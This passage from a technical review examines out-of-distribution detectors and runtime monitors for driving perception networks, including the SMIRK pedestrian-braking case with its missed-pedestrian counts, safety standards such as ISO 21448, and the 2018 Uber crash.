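On Cityscapes, rejecting less than 1% of the pixels lowers PSPNet's risk from 17.5% to 15%. On the American images, none of the networks can meet the limit without rejecting almost all pixels. The best one still has a risk of 28.6% when it rejects half of them. On several datasets, a stricter threshold raises PSPNet's risk because the distance measure rejects correct pixels before wrong ones.

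Some of the failures may come from the labels rather than the networks. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, and Henriksson and colleagues did not merge them. Some BDD100K cameras also don't face straight ahead. But the experiment used a separate range of thresholds for each image, which Henriksson and colleagues call infeasible in operation. A car with one fixed threshold might do worse.

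Coverage counts all pixels equally, so rejecting a pedestrian lowers it no more than rejecting a patch of sky of the same size. The risk also covers only the known classes, so the experiment tests known objects in new places rather than unknown objects. Henriksson and colleagues add that rejecting a prediction doesn't remove the danger. It indicates that the car should proceed with caution, and a planner that ignored rejected pixels could drive into whatever they show.

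They count a dataset as in-distribution if some threshold satisfies both requirements. By this definition, the KITTI-360 validation images are in-distribution for two of the networks and OOD for the third, so whether images are OOD depends on how the network performs on them.

### Errors or new inputs?

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should catch the network's errors, whether or not the input is new. To test the limits of novelty detection, they simulated a perfect novelty detector in 54 scenarios, combining two networks with 27 sets of new classes, altered conditions or adversarial attacks. All the scenarios used small photographs rather than road scenes.

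Even with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios, and it missed more in the other two groups. All the missed errors were on ordinary test images. The share it misses depends on how many unknown images the test contains. Suppose a network gets 630 of 10,000 ordinary images wrong. If the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, all of which the network must get wrong, the perfect detector catches 94% of the errors. If the test adds 100, it catches 14%. The second case is probably closer to driving, because unknown objects are rare on the road.

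Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking changed with the goal. Outside-the-Box, which flags features outside the range seen in training, caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD images. An error monitor should not learn to treat images as safe if the network misclassified them. When they removed those images from the data used to fit Outside-the-Box, its recall of errors rose from 75% to 77% and its precision stayed at 68%.

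Novelty detection still has a good case. A network can't correctly classify an object from a class it wasn't trained on, so every correct alarm about such an object, a sofa for example, also flags an error. Measuring errors also requires labelled examples, which engineers don't have for situations they failed to foresee. A monitor that catches 95% of the errors in a test set may catch far fewer when the errors have a different cause.

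Hodge and colleagues give another reason, which is that safety claims apply only inside a system's operational design domain, the set of conditions it was designed for. If a car designed for clear weather enters thick fog, those claims no longer apply, even if the car labels the next few frames correctly. An alarm would be useful then, although a test of error detection would count it as a false alarm.

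The disagreement is mostly about evaluation, since the same scores can serve both purposes. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images in tests of error detection, which seems the best compromise. But even a perfect error monitor would flag many harmless mistakes, such as labelling a roadside sculpture as a building.

### Tests with the car in motion

Testing the whole driving system shows whether an alarm comes in time to prevent harm. It also suits steering networks, which have no single correct output for each frame because several steering angles may be safe. Stocco and colleagues therefore counted collisions and departures from the road instead of network errors.

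In SelfOracle's tests, the weather and time of day changed while the simulated car was driving. Over 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the collisions and road departures, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. At 50 km/h, a car travels 83 metres in six seconds, which is often enough distance to stop. Because only the conditions changed, the tests don't show whether the monitor would detect an unexpected object, such as a sofa in the road. A small object may have little effect on an autoencoder that reconstructs the whole image.

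*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) moves further from novelty detection. Its monitors use a planner's outputs to learn which plans are likely to cause a collision, and a separate component decides how to react. In simulation, a high estimated risk triggers braking, so the test includes the alarm's effect on the drive. The paper notes that some recent failure detectors were motivated by driving but tested only on fixed datasets, which can't show whether anyone could act on their warnings.

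*EvoEye* (2026) tests how well monitors predict safety violations in Apollo, Baidu's complete open-source driving system. For each type of scenario, the experiment sets aside six hours of driving and uses a quarter of it to choose thresholds with false positive rates of 1% and 5%. This is a realistic way to set a threshold because it doesn't use the test data. But an hour and a half of driving is far too little to show that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm in 100 hours.

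### SMIRK: an alarm that prevents braking

In SMIRK, an OOD detector can prevent the system from braking for a detected pedestrian. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, an object detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder reconstructs the pixels in and around the bounding box. SMIRK applies full braking if the reconstruction error is below 0.004; otherwise, it treats the detection as false and does not brake.

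In most of this literature, an OOD alarm is a reason for caution, but in SMIRK it cancels an emergency stop. Borg and colleagues designed SMIRK only for pedestrians and expect other systems in the car to handle large animals and other obstacles. A sofa in the lane should therefore not trigger SMIRK, even though the car as a whole has to avoid it. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an earlier design in which a highly anomalous image would prompt a request for the driver to take over.

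Borg and colleagues chose to suppress braking after comparing two hazards. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can hardly counteract SMIRK braking hard for no reason. This argument works for driver assistance but not for a driverless car, which has no driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian.

The object detector was tested with and without the OOD check on simulated images, first on internal test data and then on separate verification data. The table gives the counts within 80 metres.

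| Data | False detections, without check | False detections, with check | Missed pedestrians, without check | Missed pedestrians, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Verification | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

On the internal data, the check removes 431 false detections and adds only 20 misses. On the verification data, the same threshold adds 2,762 misses, about nine for every false detection it removes. That ratio depends on the mix of images. Because 97% of these show a pedestrian, they offer far fewer chances for false detections than a real road would. Still, the increase in misses shows that a threshold can transfer very poorly to new data, even within one simulator and in ideal weather.

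Men account for 92% of the additional misses. Over all distances, the number of images with a missed man rose from 54 to 2,600, while the number with a missed woman rose from 74 to 87. An average over all pedestrians would have hidden this difference. The simulator has only a few human figures, so a single male figure that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly might explain it.

The overall miss rate within 50 metres is still only 3.2%, below the limit of 7%. The requirement for consecutive frames is more of a problem. SMIRK should miss a pedestrian in more than one frame in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the OOD check raised that share from 0.13% to 2.3%. Borg and colleagues nevertheless count the requirement as met, because their results use a limit of 3%.

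Once SMIRK's check has rejected an object, the object stays rejected whatever later frames show, which is the opposite of a persistence rule. This prevents SMIRK from changing its decision about a traffic cone halfway through the approach, but one false rejection can rule out braking for a pedestrian.

The tests of the complete system showed none of this. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK always braked at the first possible frame and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started 15 and 20 metres from the car, too close for it to stop. In 13 scenarios with cones, cubes and other simple shapes, it never braked. Repeating all the scenarios with slightly different distances and speeds gave no failures either.

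Those results are encouraging, but the samples are small. Even if the 26 runs with simple shapes had been a random sample of possible encounters, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. The scenarios also had clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It took the larger image test to reveal the missed men, so the detector needs its own tests in addition to tests of the complete system.

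### Standards and safety cases

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for cars, deals with malfunctions. A network that labels a sofa "road" may be running exactly as designed, so ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, including those from inadequate perception. Borg and colleagues summarise its process, based on a draft, as follows:

1. Developers identify risks and the conditions that could trigger them.
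2. They verify that the system handles the known hazardous scenarios.
3. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios and add any they find to the known ones.
4. They estimate how likely the remaining unknown scenarios are. If the risk is too high, they change the system or its requirements.

An OOD detector could help with the third step by picking out unusual scenes from recorded drives. A false alarm there takes up a reviewer's time rather than causing an emergency stop. In the fourth step, the detector could be one of the changes that reduce the risk. Borg and colleagues stress that such standards set high-level requirements and leave developers to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Compliance with the process therefore doesn't imply any particular FPR95 or false alarm rate. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

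Developers present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues suggest that OOD detection can serve as an acceptance criterion for software during development. In operation, it can help check whether the car is still within its design domain and whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. They also want developers to plan the response to each alert, including the immediate action, an assessment of its effects and the steps to correct the cause.

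Such an argument needs separate evidence for the detector because, in the SMIRK results, a component added to prevent one hazard made the other more likely.

### Evidence from crashes

Real crashes could help show whether these monitors address the failures that matter, but crash and recall reports rarely include whether an OOD detector was running. Without that information, a crash involving an unusual object isn't evidence for or against the methods, because the detector may have given the object a low OOD score, the planner may have ignored a high score, or the car may have had no detector.

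In the best-known case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system kept changing its label for her. She was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, but pedestrians are a familiar class, so a detector for new kinds of object would not necessarily have flagged her. A score computed separately for each frame could also have stayed low if the network was confident in each successive label. A monitor that compared labels over time would have had a clearer signal.

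Hodge and colleagues ask that a system in operation log any evidence that it has violated its safety requirements. If cars also recorded their OOD scores, thresholds and responses, investigators could tell whether the detector failed to raise an alarm or the car failed to respond to one.
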